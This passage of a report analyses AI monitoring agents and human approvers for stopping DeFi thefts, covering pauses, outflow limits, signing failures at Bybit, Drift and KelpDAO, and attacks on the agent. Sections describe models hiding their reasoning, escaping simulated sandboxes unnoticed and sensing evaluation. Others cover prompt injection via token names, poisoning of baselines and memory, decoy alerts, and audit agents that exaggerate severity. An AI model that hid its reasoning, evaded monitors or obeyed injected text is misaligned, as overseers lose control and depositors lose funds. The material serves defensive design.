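If such a short, narrow pause costs customers $5,000 when it is needless, the break-even precision falls to 0.005 / 38.005, or about 0.013%, so even the precision of 0.07% is high enough. At 146 false alarms a year, the total cost would be $730,000, well below the average yearly saving of $3.8 million from stopping one attack a decade. The price check would reduce the cost much further.

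This does relax the approval requirement, because nobody approves the particular pause. It works only if the pause covers the function the thief is using, so a block on new loans would not stop someone who had found a flaw in withdrawals. Narrow responses do not appear to be slower, though. In Elem and Talmon's data, interventions limited to an account or a module took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 for those covering a protocol or network.

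The rules for ending a pause also matter. After an attack left the lending protocol Resupply with $10 million in bad debt, its guardian stopped new borrowing in the affected market and paused withdrawals from the insurance pool. Resupply said ending the pause required a formal governance vote. Requiring a vote is reasonable after a confirmed theft, but after a brief false alarm it would prolong the disruption for days.

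### Limits on how fast money can leave

A limit on outflows gives people more time, and it works without anyone deciding whether a transaction is an attack. If Millbrook let no more than $2.5 million leave in any hour, an attack draining $2 million a minute would reach the limit after 75 seconds. The loss during a 20-minute approval would then be at most $2.5 million instead of $40 million, as long as the attacker could not get around the limit.

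The limit also weakens the case for an automatic pause. A pause after one minute would still leave a loss of $2 million, so it would save only another $500,000. The break-even point would rise to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. A detector on its own would be far below that, although a system that first gathered strong evidence might reach it.

For example, the security company Sigma Prime reports that in October 2025 an attacker took $1.8 million from six old lending contracts belonging to Abracadabra. Caps on how much those contracts could lend limited the loss, and the project was able to cover it from its treasury.

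Limits have to cover every way of taking value, including the creation of new tokens. Four Pillars analysed the theft from the stablecoin issuer Resolv and found that the minting function had no cap per transaction and no check that new tokens matched the deposit. A single key could mint tokens, but pausing the protocol needed a multisig, so several people had to coordinate to stop the theft. Four Pillars also found that an automated supply of liquidity had increased the damage, so a team has to consider what its other automatic systems will keep doing during an attack.

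The main drawback of an outflow limit is that it applies every day, not just during attacks. A depositor with $10 million in Millbrook would need at least four hours to withdraw it all. In a panic, all depositors would compete for the same $2.5 million each hour, and the fastest would get their money out first.

### Rescues that overtake the thief

If an attack is visible in the mempool, a defender can sometimes front-run it by making the same trade first, then return the money to its owners. This can protect a contract that can't be paused, but there may be only seconds to act, so a person can't approve each rescue.

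APE and STING are research systems that automatically copy a profitable pending transaction and redirect its proceeds. APE analyses how data moves through the transaction. STING also looks for signs that a contract belongs to an attacker, such as the source of its funding and whether its code is public. FlashGuard, a proposed defence against flash-loan attacks, instead sends a small transaction that changes the state of the target contract so that the attacker's transaction fails.

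TxRay can also imitate attacks. Wang and colleagues report that it covered 15.6% more opportunities than STING and 65.5% more than APE on past attacks from August 2021 to July 2022. However, it takes about an hour to reproduce an attack, much too long to overtake a pending transaction. It would be more useful for rescuing money from similar contracts that nobody has attacked yet.

Private transactions rule out this kind of rescue unless the defender works with block producers. Whoever overtakes the thief also might not return the money. In the DFX attack, a trading bot extracted about $3.2 million of the $7.5 million, and the bot's own address held the money afterwards.

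Some companies sell rescues as a service. One of them, BlockSec, says its monitoring platform has blocked more than 20 attacks, but that figure does not show how many rescue attempts failed or how often the system interfered with harmless transactions.

Before the 2025 attack, Balancer's token holders had adopted a Safe Harbor Agreement, which permits outsiders to rescue funds on set terms. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, explain that rescuers must return everything and identify themselves, and can then receive 10% of the value, up to $1 million. Outside rescuers recovered about $3.86 million on four networks. Those on Arbitrum gave up their reward by declining to identify themselves or complete the checks.

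Slow human decisions can still save money that an attacker has overlooked. Certora and Balancer also rescued about $4.1 million from older pools that nobody had attacked yet. Block numbers in the proposal suggest that this happened about nine days after the first theft, when people knew the correct cause and had time to plan the operation.

### Rules that block a transaction before it runs

A pause comes too late to stop a theft that finishes in one transaction, but a rule that the network enforces beforehand can stop it. Elem and Talmon describe the Credible Layer, a system from Phylax in which developers write "assertions" describing outcomes that should never occur. The operator that orders a network's transactions simulates each one and drops any that would cause such an outcome. This check also covers private transactions, because the operator can see them. Linea, a network that runs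 on top of Ethereum, added the system in January 2026.

People have already approved the rule, so nobody has to approve each decision. The early users Elem and Talmon list have one to six assertions each. Euler, for example, has one that prevents a single transaction from making a healthy account open to liquidation.

Elem and Talmon write that the system gives "zero false positives by construction". This is true only in the sense that, if the software works correctly, it blocks no transaction that obeys the rules. It can still block a harmless transaction if a rule is too broad.

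During a market crash, an honest update to an oracle's price can open many healthy accounts to liquidation at once. If Euler's rule also covered price updates, the operator would drop correct prices just when lenders needed them. Developers can exclude price updates from the rule, but only if they anticipate the problem. Ghosh's Proof-Gated Signing, which also relies on exact rules, had the same problem with a few unusually large trades.

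Some rules are much safer than others. After the 2025 attack, Balancer added protections to its newer version that stop anyone from borrowing more of a token than will ever exist. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that Balancer saw no legitimate reason for such borrowing. Such a rule could plausibly never block a legitimate transaction. Balancer put it in the pools, so it does not depend on the network's operator. New pools also have a longer period in which someone can pause them.

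On a network with the Credible Layer, depositors must trust the operator to apply the rules correctly and not to block other transactions. Ethereum itself has many independent block producers, so a protocol there can't rely on one operator to check every transaction.

An assertion also doesn't prevent losses that nobody foresaw when writing it. At the oracle's price of $6, the Millbrook loan satisfied the rule that collateral must be worth more than the debt. An assertion that also compared the oracle with another market would have blocked the loan. But it would need the same allowance for crashes and thin markets as the price alert, and any mistake would block honest borrowers immediately, with no keyholder to notice the error first.

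## Do human approvers catch mistakes?

Keyholders can stop an error only if they notice it. In at least three large thefts since 2024, the people trusted to approve transactions signed the harmful ones.

### Signing something other than what the screen shows

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit. The ether was in a cold wallet, an account whose keys stay offline, and transfers needed at least three signatures. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article, reports that the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer. Zhou learned that the ether was gone half an hour later, when the chief financial officer phoned him.

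In an interim report described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), the forensic firm Sygnia traced the attack to the computer of a developer at Safe, which makes the wallet software. The attackers used that computer to alter Safe's web page so that it behaved maliciously only for Bybit.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the signers saw. The web page probably showed the intended transfer, but the signing devices received a different transaction. The destination address had changed, and the call type had changed from 0 to 1. Type 1 is a delegate call, which runs another contract's code with the wallet's powers. Here, that code gave the attackers control of the wallet.

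A careful signer at Bybit could have spotted the 1 that marked the transaction as a delegate call. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM says that the signers approved it without checking the full details on the signing device. But Bybit had approved a similar delegate call in January, so the 1 alone would not have looked alarming. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) concludes that the data was too complex for a person to verify. Telling signers to check more carefully would probably not have helped much.

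The lending protocol Radiant Capital lost more than $50 million in October 2024, even though its signers checked the transactions. According to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*, the attackers posed as a former contractor and sent engineers a file that led to several computers being infected. Radiant said its team had simulated the transactions and verified the data, and that these checks "showed no obvious discrepancies". The signers' screens showed harmless transactions while their devices signed malicious ones. Halborn adds that occasional failed transactions were normal at Radiant, so the attackers could collect signatures without obviously disrupting the routine.

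Safe, whose software Radiant also used, told CryptoSlate that the cause was "a blind signing error", meaning people had approved data they could not read. Safe denied that anyone had compromised its web page. Both accounts could be true, because malware on a signer's own computer can change a page after it arrives.

BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that two of the five members of Drift's security council signed harmful transactions well before the attacker used them in the theft of April 2026. A signed transaction on the Solana blockchain normally expires after roughly 90 seconds, but these used an option that kept them valid indefinitely. Drift replaced a council member on 27 March, which made the old signatures useless, but the attacker had apparently collected new ones by 30 March.

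On 1 April Drift made a test withdrawal, and about a minute later the attacker sent the signed transactions. No timelock delayed them. With administrative control, the attacker then made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

BlockSec's account, published two days after the theft, suggested that phishing or misleading requests were involved. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* also describes malicious code that the attackers distributed through a legitimate app store, and Drift later said it had removed "compromised wallets" from the multisig. It is therefore unclear whether the signers misread accurate transaction details or, as at Bybit, their screens showed false ones.

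None of these requests came from an AI agent. The thefts also can't show how often signers refuse a bad request, because refusals are rarely reported.

### Why more signers may not mean more protection

Suppose that each of Millbrook's five keyholders has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a particular bad request, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two approve it is

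1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8.1%

Requiring two of five signatures is barely better than relying on one person, because an attacker can try all five signers and needs to fool only two. Requiring three would cut the attacker's chance of success to about 0.9%. After it was robbed, Radiant reduced its signers from eleven to seven and required four signatures, which gives about 0.3% under the same assumptions.

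These figures hold only if signers make mistakes independently. At Bybit, every signer relied on the same altered page. Requiring more signatures does not help if the same false page fools every signer.

A higher threshold also slows the response, so it suits upgrades better than pauses.

### Convincing reports that are wrong

An agent can also mislead keyholders whose screens are accurate, because its evidence may look stronger than it is. Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, describes how the Ethereum Foundation uses agents to audit code. The agents' reports include an explanation, a suggested severity and a demonstration that runs. These features, especially the demonstration, make a report easy to trust.

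The foundation's team repeatedly saw demonstrations that succeeded for the wrong reason. Some crashes happened only in a test version of the software. Others needed an internal value that no attacker could have supplied. Some mathematical proofs were valid but irrelevant, because they proved statements that would be true whatever the code did. A simulation at Millbrook could mislead keyholders in the same way, for example if the agent gave its test account more of a token than anyone could buy.

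The agents also tended to exaggerate a flaw's severity to match a dramatic write-up. Baxevanis cites a separate project at Anthropic that generated about a thousand bug reports. Even among the top reports, selected by ranking and expert review, about one in seven was invalid.

Baxevanis's examples come from audits, where reviewers have more time than keyholders do during a theft. Part of the team's method would still work at Millbrook. The team accepts a finding only if its demonstration runs for someone who didn't write it, and then checks whether a real attacker could reach the flaw in a normal configuration. Millbrook's software could rerun each simulation using only the tokens and permissions the suspect account has.

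### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Many false alarms can cause alert fatigue, a loss of attention that may lead a keyholder to ignore a request to stop a real theft. Keyholders may also approve a needless pause because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it. The same person can make both mistakes, by ignoring raw alerts and signing whatever the agent recommends.

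The thefts above don't show how large either effect is among keyholders. Error rates from hospitals or corporate security desks would not apply directly to DeFi, because keyholders get fewer requests, often at night, and may have only minutes to decide.

A team can't find out from its approval rate either. Keyholders who approve 95% of requests may have an excellent agent, or they may have stopped reading. What matters is whether they approve justified requests more often than unjustified ones:

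odds that an approved pause is justified = odds before review × (share of justified requests approved / share of unjustified requests approved)

Suppose that one in five of the agent's requests is justified, about the share of correct targets estimated for DeXposure-Claw in a typical week with strong recommendations. If keyholders approve 95% of the justified requests and 20% of the others, 54% of pauses are justified. If they approve 95% of both, the share stays at 20%, so requiring approval delays pauses without making them more likely to be justified. If they approve only 10% of both, the share is still 20%, and they also miss most of the real attacks.

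### Do the agent's reasons show why it reached its verdict?

Keyholders may not catch a bad verdict by reading the agent's justification in an approval request, because it may not match how the model reached the verdict. Many language models write out their working in a text called the chain of thought before they answer. The justification is a separate text that the model writes for its readers.

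Safety researchers have mostly studied the chain of thought, which is becoming a less reliable guide. The UK AI Security Institute tested models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report on those tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some properties weakened faster than they had expected.

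According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models in the test was about six minutes. Comparing a token's price on several exchanges is probably much easier than such a problem, so an agent could decide a case like Millbrook's before writing any explanation.

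Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use, so the result shows only that an agent reviewing alerts could hide its reasons.

In another test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused, and the researchers had turned off its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially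 when bad behaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning.

OpenAI's findings changed within the year. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. It based this on how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write, two measures that it calls imperfect.

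Developers may be able to slow this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. The training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. However, a protocol's team usually buys access to a model and can't retrain it this way. Reasoning that matches a model's verdict can also still be wrong.

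Keyholders can check much of the evidence without knowing why the agent cited it. If the token trades at $1.10 on three exchanges, Millbrook has a problem regardless of why the agent flagged it. The agent's actual reason matters more for later cases. For example, an agent might recommend a pause whenever an account is new and then look for supporting evidence, and nobody would notice until a new account took out a legitimate loan.

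Engineers can look for this by changing one fact at a time. They could give the agent one copy of the Millbrook case in which the account is two years old, and another in which every exchange shows a price of $6. The agent's verdict should stay the same for the first copy and change for the second. The copies must look realistic, because a model may behave differently if a case looks like a test. In 96% of the runs in one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

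### Matching remedies to failures

The evidence for most remedies comes from studying past failures, not from measuring how well the remedies work.

| Failure | Remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The device signs something other than what the screen shows | Decode the data on a second device | Rivas and colleagues' analysis of Bybit |
| People can't read the data | Allow only a few simple calls | Trail of Bits' and Rivas and colleagues' recommendations after Bybit |
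| An attacker stores a signature for later | Short expiry times, and a timelock on major powers | The sequence of events at Drift |
| A report is convincing but wrong | An independent rerun and a required rival explanation | The Ethereum Foundation's practice in code audits, for the rerun; reasoning, for the rival explanation |
| Keyholders stop paying attention | Fewer requests, planted tests and rotation | Reasoning from the causes of inattention |
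| Nobody answers | A default agreed in advance | Comparing the cost of a short pause with the cost of waiting |

A second device has to decode the exact data about to be signed, using software that does not depend on the web page that produced the request. A second browser window showing the same page would have given Bybit's signers the same false information. Rivas and colleagues argue that a hardware wallet with a readable display can help even when an attacker controls the signer's laptop.

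The display is limited because the common format for readable signing can't explain an instruction nested inside another. Trail of Bits recommends a newer standard, EIP-7730, which lets developers describe how wallets should present a contract's calls. Simplifying the calls also helps. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends disabling delegate calls, or making each signature valid for only one specific piece of code. At Millbrook, a device would need to show little more than `pauseBorrowing()` and the contract's address.

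Ordinary software could also have caught the Bybit attack after the first signature. The altered page attached that signature to the original transfer, though the two did not match, and sent both to the other signers. Safe has since added a check that rejects such mismatches. Signatures sent to Safe's service are effectively public, so a monitoring agent could run the same check and warn the remaining signers.

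If the agent writes both the verdict and the rival explanation, it may choose a rival that is easy to dismiss. A second agent could write the rival explanation from the raw evidence without seeing the verdict. Millbrook could also show keyholders the prices and the trace first, and the recommendation only after they had recorded their own view. This adds some delay, so it suits upgrade requests better than requests to stop a theft in progress.

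A team can test whether keyholders read what they sign by occasionally sending them a request with a deliberate fault. For example, the request could be described as pausing the protocol, while the signing device shows a function that does nothing. An attentive keyholder would notice the mismatch and refuse, and no harm is done if someone signs. The tests should also include valid requests responding to replays of real attacks, or keyholders will learn that refusing is always safe.

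A few tests are weak evidence that a keyholder reliably catches faults. A keyholder who misses 22% of faults would have about a 5% chance of catching the faults in all 12 monthly tests in a year, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. If all five keyholders caught all 12, the 60 results would suggest an average miss rate below about 5%. Lido requires committees to send regular test transactions, but these confirm that the committees can still sign, not that they would refuse a bad request.

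**Fewer requests and rotation.** The price check described earlier would reduce Millbrook's alerts from 146 a year to one or two, so keyholders would be less likely to sign out of habit. They would also get very little practice, which makes planted tests more important. Rotating who is on call gives people rest, but the team should change the multisig's signers only when necessary. BlockSec points out that people expect unusual signing requests during a changeover, which may have helped Drift's attacker replace the lost signatures within three days.

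Even attentive keyholders are sometimes asleep. If each of Millbrook's five keyholders has a 50% chance of answering within ten minutes, at least two will answer in that time 81% of the time. If each keyholder's chance falls to 20% at night, this drops to 26%. Requiring one signature instead of two would help, but one keyholder's mistake could then go through unchecked.

The right default when no one answers depends on how much harm the action could do. An upgrade should never go ahead without approval. For a short pause on new loans, the keyholders could agree in advance that the software will act if no one answers within five minutes and the oracle's price still differs sharply from prices elsewhere. The log should record such a pause as automatic.

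Only the keyholders should be able to extend it, as with the 30-minute pause described earlier. Elem and Talmon compare emergency powers in DeFi with government emergency powers, which can outlast the crisis that justified them. Israel, for example, has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency since 1948.

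## How can attackers mislead the agent or misuse its powers?

The monitoring agent can't move money, but an attacker can still gain by fooling it. If the agent dismisses a real alert, a thief has more time. If it recommends a needless pause and a human approves it, honest customers can't use the protocol, and some people profit from that.

### Hostile text

Anyone can write text on a blockchain. People name the tokens they create, describe their governance proposals and attach messages to payments. *Talking Transactions* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 867,140 Ethereum transactions with informative messages between July 2015 and February 2024, from nearly 60,000 senders. About half contained ordinary language, and the rest contained only items such as links or wallet addresses. The count leaves out token names and proposals, so an agent may encounter much more text.

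Some of the text is useful evidence. About 24% of English messages dealt with security, including warnings about scams and appeals from victims. An agent that ignored all messages would miss this evidence, but anyone can post a false warning or vouch for a thief.

A more direct danger is prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions contained in text it should treat as evidence. The model receives its operator's instructions and the evidence as one sequence of text, and it can confuse the two. At Millbrook, for example, the borrower's token could have a name containing an instruction to close the alert. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI agents in commerce, list token names, contract descriptions and transaction messages as places where such instructions could appear.

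Injected instructions can also spread between agents. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment in which such instructions copied themselves through a network of agents from a single entry point. In systems like Blockaid's and TxRay's, specialist agents pass findings to each other, so the receiving agent should also treat those findings as data rather than instructions.

The basic defence is to separate data from instructions. Developers can train or prompt a model to prioritise its operator's instructions over anything in the evidence, but this still relies on the model to tell them apart. It is safer to keep hostile text away from the model that reaches the verdict. Fixed code can give that model the token's address, balances and trace, and replace the token's name with a neutral label. If the text is relevant to the verdict, a second model without tools can read it and choose from a few fixed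 answers, such as "scam warning" or "advertisement". An attacker might still cause the second model to choose the wrong answer, but could not use it to pass an instruction to the first.

This doesn't work for governance proposals, because the agent has to compare each proposal's description with its code. A hostile description might mislead the model into accepting an action that it should question. A rule outside the model could require a person to review every proposal that changes administrators or moves a large sum, whatever the model's verdict.

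Mao and colleagues consider checks on an agent's proposed actions the most robust single defence, because they apply however the model went wrong. Filtering hostile text beforehand takes fewer resources, but it can remove real evidence, such as a headline about a market crash. For a monitoring agent, checks on actions can stop a needless pause, but they can't catch a wrongly dismissed alert, because there is no action to check. Dismissals therefore need their own rules, such as the one that rejects a verdict of "harmless" on a large Millbrook loan until the agent has compared prices.

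### The KelpDAO theft

A model that refuses a hostile instruction may still rely on false information. In Ghosh's small test of wallet agents, Claude Opus resisted five of six planted traps but proposed a deposit into a fake bridge that appeared in the documentation. False data can also mislead ordinary software, as the theft from Kelp DAO in April 2026 showed.

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token backed by deposits of ether. Its bridge locks rsETH on Ethereum and issues copies on other networks. When someone destroys copies on another network, the bridge releases the same amount on Ethereum. On 18 April the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, although nobody had destroyed any copies. The ether that Arbitrum's Security Council later froze was part of the proceeds.

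The bridge relied on a verification service run by the company LayerZero. The service reads the other network through nodes, which are servers that answer questions about a blockchain, and signs a statement that a transfer has taken place. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes how the attackers misled it:

1. On 6 March they tricked a LayerZero developer into installing malware.
2. They used the developer's access to alter two of the company's own nodes.
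3. On 18 April they flooded outside data providers with traffic, which left the service relying on the two altered nodes.
4. Those nodes reported a transfer that had never happened, and the service signed for it.

The service required two of its three signers to agree, and Hypernative's *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026) reports that two did. This requirement gave no protection because the signers relied on the same false data, much as Bybit's signers had relied on the same false page. The attackers did not steal the signing keys, and the contracts worked as designed.

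LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) explains that the company's own monitoring missed the attack because the altered nodes gave false answers only to the verification service and correct answers to everyone else. Comparing the two sets of answers would have exposed the attack, and LayerZero says it is now developing a check that does this.

Anyone with correct data could tell that the transfer, supposedly from a network called Unichain, was false. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* says that Ethereum accepted message number 308 from Unichain when Unichain had sent only 307. Hypernative found only about 49 rsETH on Unichain, so 116,500 could not have come from there. Ordinary software can make both checks. Hypernative says it raised an alert in the same block as the theft, but by then the bridge had already released the tokens. To prevent the loss, the bridge would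 have had to make such a check before releasing them.

A second verification service might also have refused to sign, but Kelp's bridge required only one. Kelp DAO's *Incident Response* (2026) attributed the failure to infrastructure outside its control, while LayerZero blamed Kelp for relying on a single verifier. Kelp replied that a single verifier was the default in LayerZero's documentation, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit*. LayerZero later said that Kelp had reduced the number of required verifiers from two to one. It also conceded that it should not have acted as the sole verifier for high-value transactions, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*.

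Many other applications took the same risk. Kelp cited an analysis that found 47% of about 2,665 LayerZero applications had a single verifier, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit*.

### How long the response took

The theft took place at 17:35 UTC, and Kelp's emergency multisig paused the protocol's core contracts 46 minutes later, at 18:21, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026), which reconstructed the times from the blockchain. At 18:26 and 18:28 the attacker tried and failed to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $100 million. The Block credits the pause with stopping these attempts, while Aave's report says that Kelp had already frozen the receiving address.

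Other protocols had less protection. The attacker deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH at Aave as collateral and borrowed about $193 million. Aave's price source still valued the tokens as if the theft had not happened. Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026) says its guardian began freezing the rsETH markets at 18:52, 77 minutes after the theft. A lending protocol that accepts bridged tokens therefore needs to watch the bridge as well as its own contracts.

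### Choosing independent data sources

A monitor that relies on one data provider can fail in the same way as LayerZero's verification service. If that provider returned false balances, Millbrook's agent could investigate carefully, cite every record correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. A person who checked the agent's evidence through the same provider would see the same false balances.

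Separate servers can still share a weakness. LayerZero's two nodes ran in different regions with no direct connection, but one developer had access to both. Since the theft, LayerZero has required agreement between sources that differ in provider, hosting and location. It is also writing a second version of its verification software, and plans to require both versions to sign for each message.

Millbrook could use three providers with different owners and require two to agree. If only one responds, the monitor should report that its data are unreliable and call the keyholders. Software often falls back on whichever source still works, which is sensible in an ordinary outage but lets an attacker choose the monitor's source during an attack.

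Such an alert might have given useful warning in the KelpDAO case, between 15 and 65 minutes before the theft. The range is wide because LayerZero gave the start of the flood as 17:20 UTC in its first statement but 16:30 in its later report.

Agreement between providers shows only that they have read the blockchain correctly. If an attacker has manipulated Millbrook's oracle, all three providers will correctly report the false price.

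### Evasion and slow retraining

An attacker can also try to avoid triggering an alert. Private transactions hide an attack from anyone watching the mempool, and LookAhead's results showed that disguised contracts can get past a detector that inspects new code.

A slower method is baseline poisoning, which means changing what the detector treats as normal. Many detectors keep learning after deployment. If they add every unflagged transaction to their baseline, an attacker can shift it with a long series of harmless transactions.

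Suppose that Millbrook's detector flags any loan more than twice the running average, and updates the average after each unflagged loan:

new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × new loan

A loan of exactly twice the average passes and raises the average by 1%. About 70 such loans in a row would double the average, and about 230 would multiply it by ten. Loans to ordinary customers would pull the average back down, so an attacker would need more loans than this, but none of them would trigger an alert.

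HOUSTON is vulnerable to a different version of the same problem, because it treats a new sequence of calls as normal once the sequence has occurred. A harmless first use can therefore prevent an alert on a later, harmful one. The first use does raise an alert, but a reviewer who examines only that transaction will correctly find no theft. HOUSTON's test results don't show how well it would resist this, because the attackers in the historical data had no reason to prepare for a detector that wasn't yet running.

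Attackers can also exploit the agent's verdicts and memory. Blockaid trains its detector on the agent's verdicts, so a hostile message that led the agent to clear one transaction could also make the detector less likely to flag similar ones. If an agent keeps notes between cases, a false note can influence later investigations. Mao and colleagues warn that this is hard to notice because the agent's behaviour changes gradually.

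Several measures would make slow retraining harder:

- A fixed limit, such as an alert on any loan above $1 million to a new account, does not move with the average.
- A second copy of the detector, frozen three months earlier, can run beside the current one. A transaction that only the frozen copy flags may be part of a gradual shift.
- A new pattern can continue to raise alerts until several unrelated accounts have used it. This is weaker than it sounds, because one person can open many accounts.
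- The agent's notes can carry a source and an expiry date, as Mao and colleagues recommend, and software can compare them with the blockchain's records.
- A person can check any verdict that relied on outside text before it becomes training data.

The frozen copy would keep triggering alerts about legitimate changes, such as Conic Finance's new pool, until someone updated it. Mao and colleagues describe long-term monitoring for gradual manipulation as immature and call for measures that work over days or weeks instead of one transaction at a time.

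### Decoy alerts

An attacker can surround a real attack with decoy transactions that set off false alarms. A decoy only has to look suspicious, so it may cost little more than the transaction fee, but the defender has to investigate it.

Suppose 200 decoys reach Millbrook within an hour. A person spending 15 minutes on each would need 50 hours to check them. Ten agents working in parallel at TxRay's median of 29 minutes per alert would need nearly ten hours and cost about $630. Dismissing a false alarm should be quicker than explaining an attack, but even at five minutes per alert, the agents would need 1 hour and 40 minutes. If they took alerts in order of arrival, a real theft at the end of the queue could be over long before anyone looked at it.

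The order of the review queue matters more than the total workload. Fixed code could simulate how much money each suspicious pattern could remove from the protocol and put the largest amounts first. An attacker could imitate a large theft by depositing and withdrawing their own money, but would need a lot of capital to do it repeatedly.

Software can also group alerts that share a source of funds or a contract. Reviewers should not dismiss a whole group after checking one alert, because the real attack may be among the decoys. They could check the most dangerous transaction in each group separately. The detector should not raise its alarm threshold during a flood of alerts, since that might hide the alert for the real attack.

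A sudden flood of alerts is a reason to call the keyholders. They should receive one message about it instead of 200 requests, because the fatigue described in the previous section could lead them to ignore a genuine request. Mao and colleagues do not include decoy alerts among their 12 attack routes. The defences suggested here are based on reasoning, not on tests of a live DeFi monitor.

### Provoked pauses and stolen keys

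Some people would benefit if a protocol were paused needlessly. A borrower close to liquidation might want liquidations to stop, and someone who had bet against the protocol's token might want its customers to panic. Either could trigger a false alarm by staging activity that looks like an attack, without having to steal anything.

The emergency response to the KelpDAO theft affected even a treasury that held no rsETH directly, although nobody staged the theft to provoke that response. KPK, which manages the treasury for Balancer's governing organisation, says in *rsETH Exploit* that it received an alert at 18:54 UTC and prepared to withdraw money from Compound as a precaution. By 19:07, before it could do so, Compound had paused three markets and blocked withdrawals. The Pause Guardian described by Gauntlet can't stop withdrawals, so Compound must have used a wider power over these markets.

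Aave first froze only rsETH and its wrapped form, leaving repayments and liquidations open. Two days later it also froze wrapped ether, a token version of ether, on several networks. BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) puts the reserves in the affected markets at about $6.7 billion and says the freeze locked in depositors who had never used rsETH. Four days after the theft, Aave had reopened only one of six markets.

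The main reason depositors could not withdraw was probably a shortage of wrapped ether rather than the freeze. According to Aave's report, borrowers had taken almost all of it, leaving less than $20 on each of five networks. BlockSec itself argues that Aave had to act to prevent further losses. Even so, someone who wanted to trap other people's money could try to provoke a similar freeze.

Human approval helps because an attacker must convince two keyholders instead of satisfying a rule. Automatic pauses are more vulnerable. An attacker could trigger Millbrook's 30-minute pause on new loans by moving the comparison prices while no keyholder was answering. Because the comparison uses the median of three exchanges, the attacker would have to move prices on two of them.

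The attacker could repeat the trick unless the contract limited how often the software may pause. A limit of one automatic pause a day would cap the disruption at 30 minutes a day, about 2% of the time. But an attacker could then provoke a harmless pause to use up the day's allowance before starting the real theft. Millbrook should therefore keep two keyholders on call after any automatic pause until the software can pause again.

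An attacker who stole the key that Hypernative uses to pause Parallel could stop people from redeeming the stablecoin, but could not take the collateral. Narrow permissions limit the damage from a stolen key, as they do when the agent malfunctions. Mao and colleagues recommend giving agents permissions for a specific task and keeping signing keys separate from the language model. This separation prevents injected text from making the agent reveal a key.

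At Millbrook, the pause contract could enforce several further limits:

- No pause can block repayments or additions of collateral.
- The keyholders can replace the software's key without its consent.
- Lifting a pause early needs more signatures than starting one, so that a thief with two keyholders' keys can't reopen the protocol during an attack.

Blocking withdrawals is harder to rule out completely. If the flaw is in the withdrawal function, a thief can keep taking funds until the function is paused, but the pause also stops everyone else from withdrawing. Millbrook could require three signatures for that pause and make it expire within hours unless more keyholders agreed to extend it.

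### When several models make the same mistake

A team can have several models review each alert, so that an attacker has to fool all of them. This helps less if the models fail on the same cases.

Suppose that a hostile message has a 10% chance of fooling each of three models, and that the system dismisses an alert only if all three agree. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrong dismissal is

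0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If each model is wrong 10% of the time, and half of those mistakes come from a weakness that all three share, that weakness alone makes all three wrong together 5% of the time. A wrong dismissal is then about 50 times as likely as it would be if their mistakes were independent.

Copies of one model with different instructions are especially likely to share weaknesses. TxRay's analyser and challenger have different tasks, but the system is built on GPT-5.1, so a message that misleads one might also mislead the other. Mao and colleagues argue that one attack could compromise every automated signer that uses the same model. Models from different companies should be safer, but they may still share weaknesses because developers train them on similar data.

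Different models can't correct false data that they all receive. At least one check should therefore apply fixed rules to data from a separate source, for example by comparing a bridge's message numbers on both networks. Requiring every model to agree before dismissing an alert also sends more false alarms to people, because one mistaken model can keep it open.

The survey gives little evidence of how well these defences work in finance. Mao and colleagues say that general security tests for agents omit many attacks specific to finance, and that independent tests with irreversible blockchain transactions are still an open challenge. Ghosh's wallet test used a local copy of a blockchain, without live monitoring.

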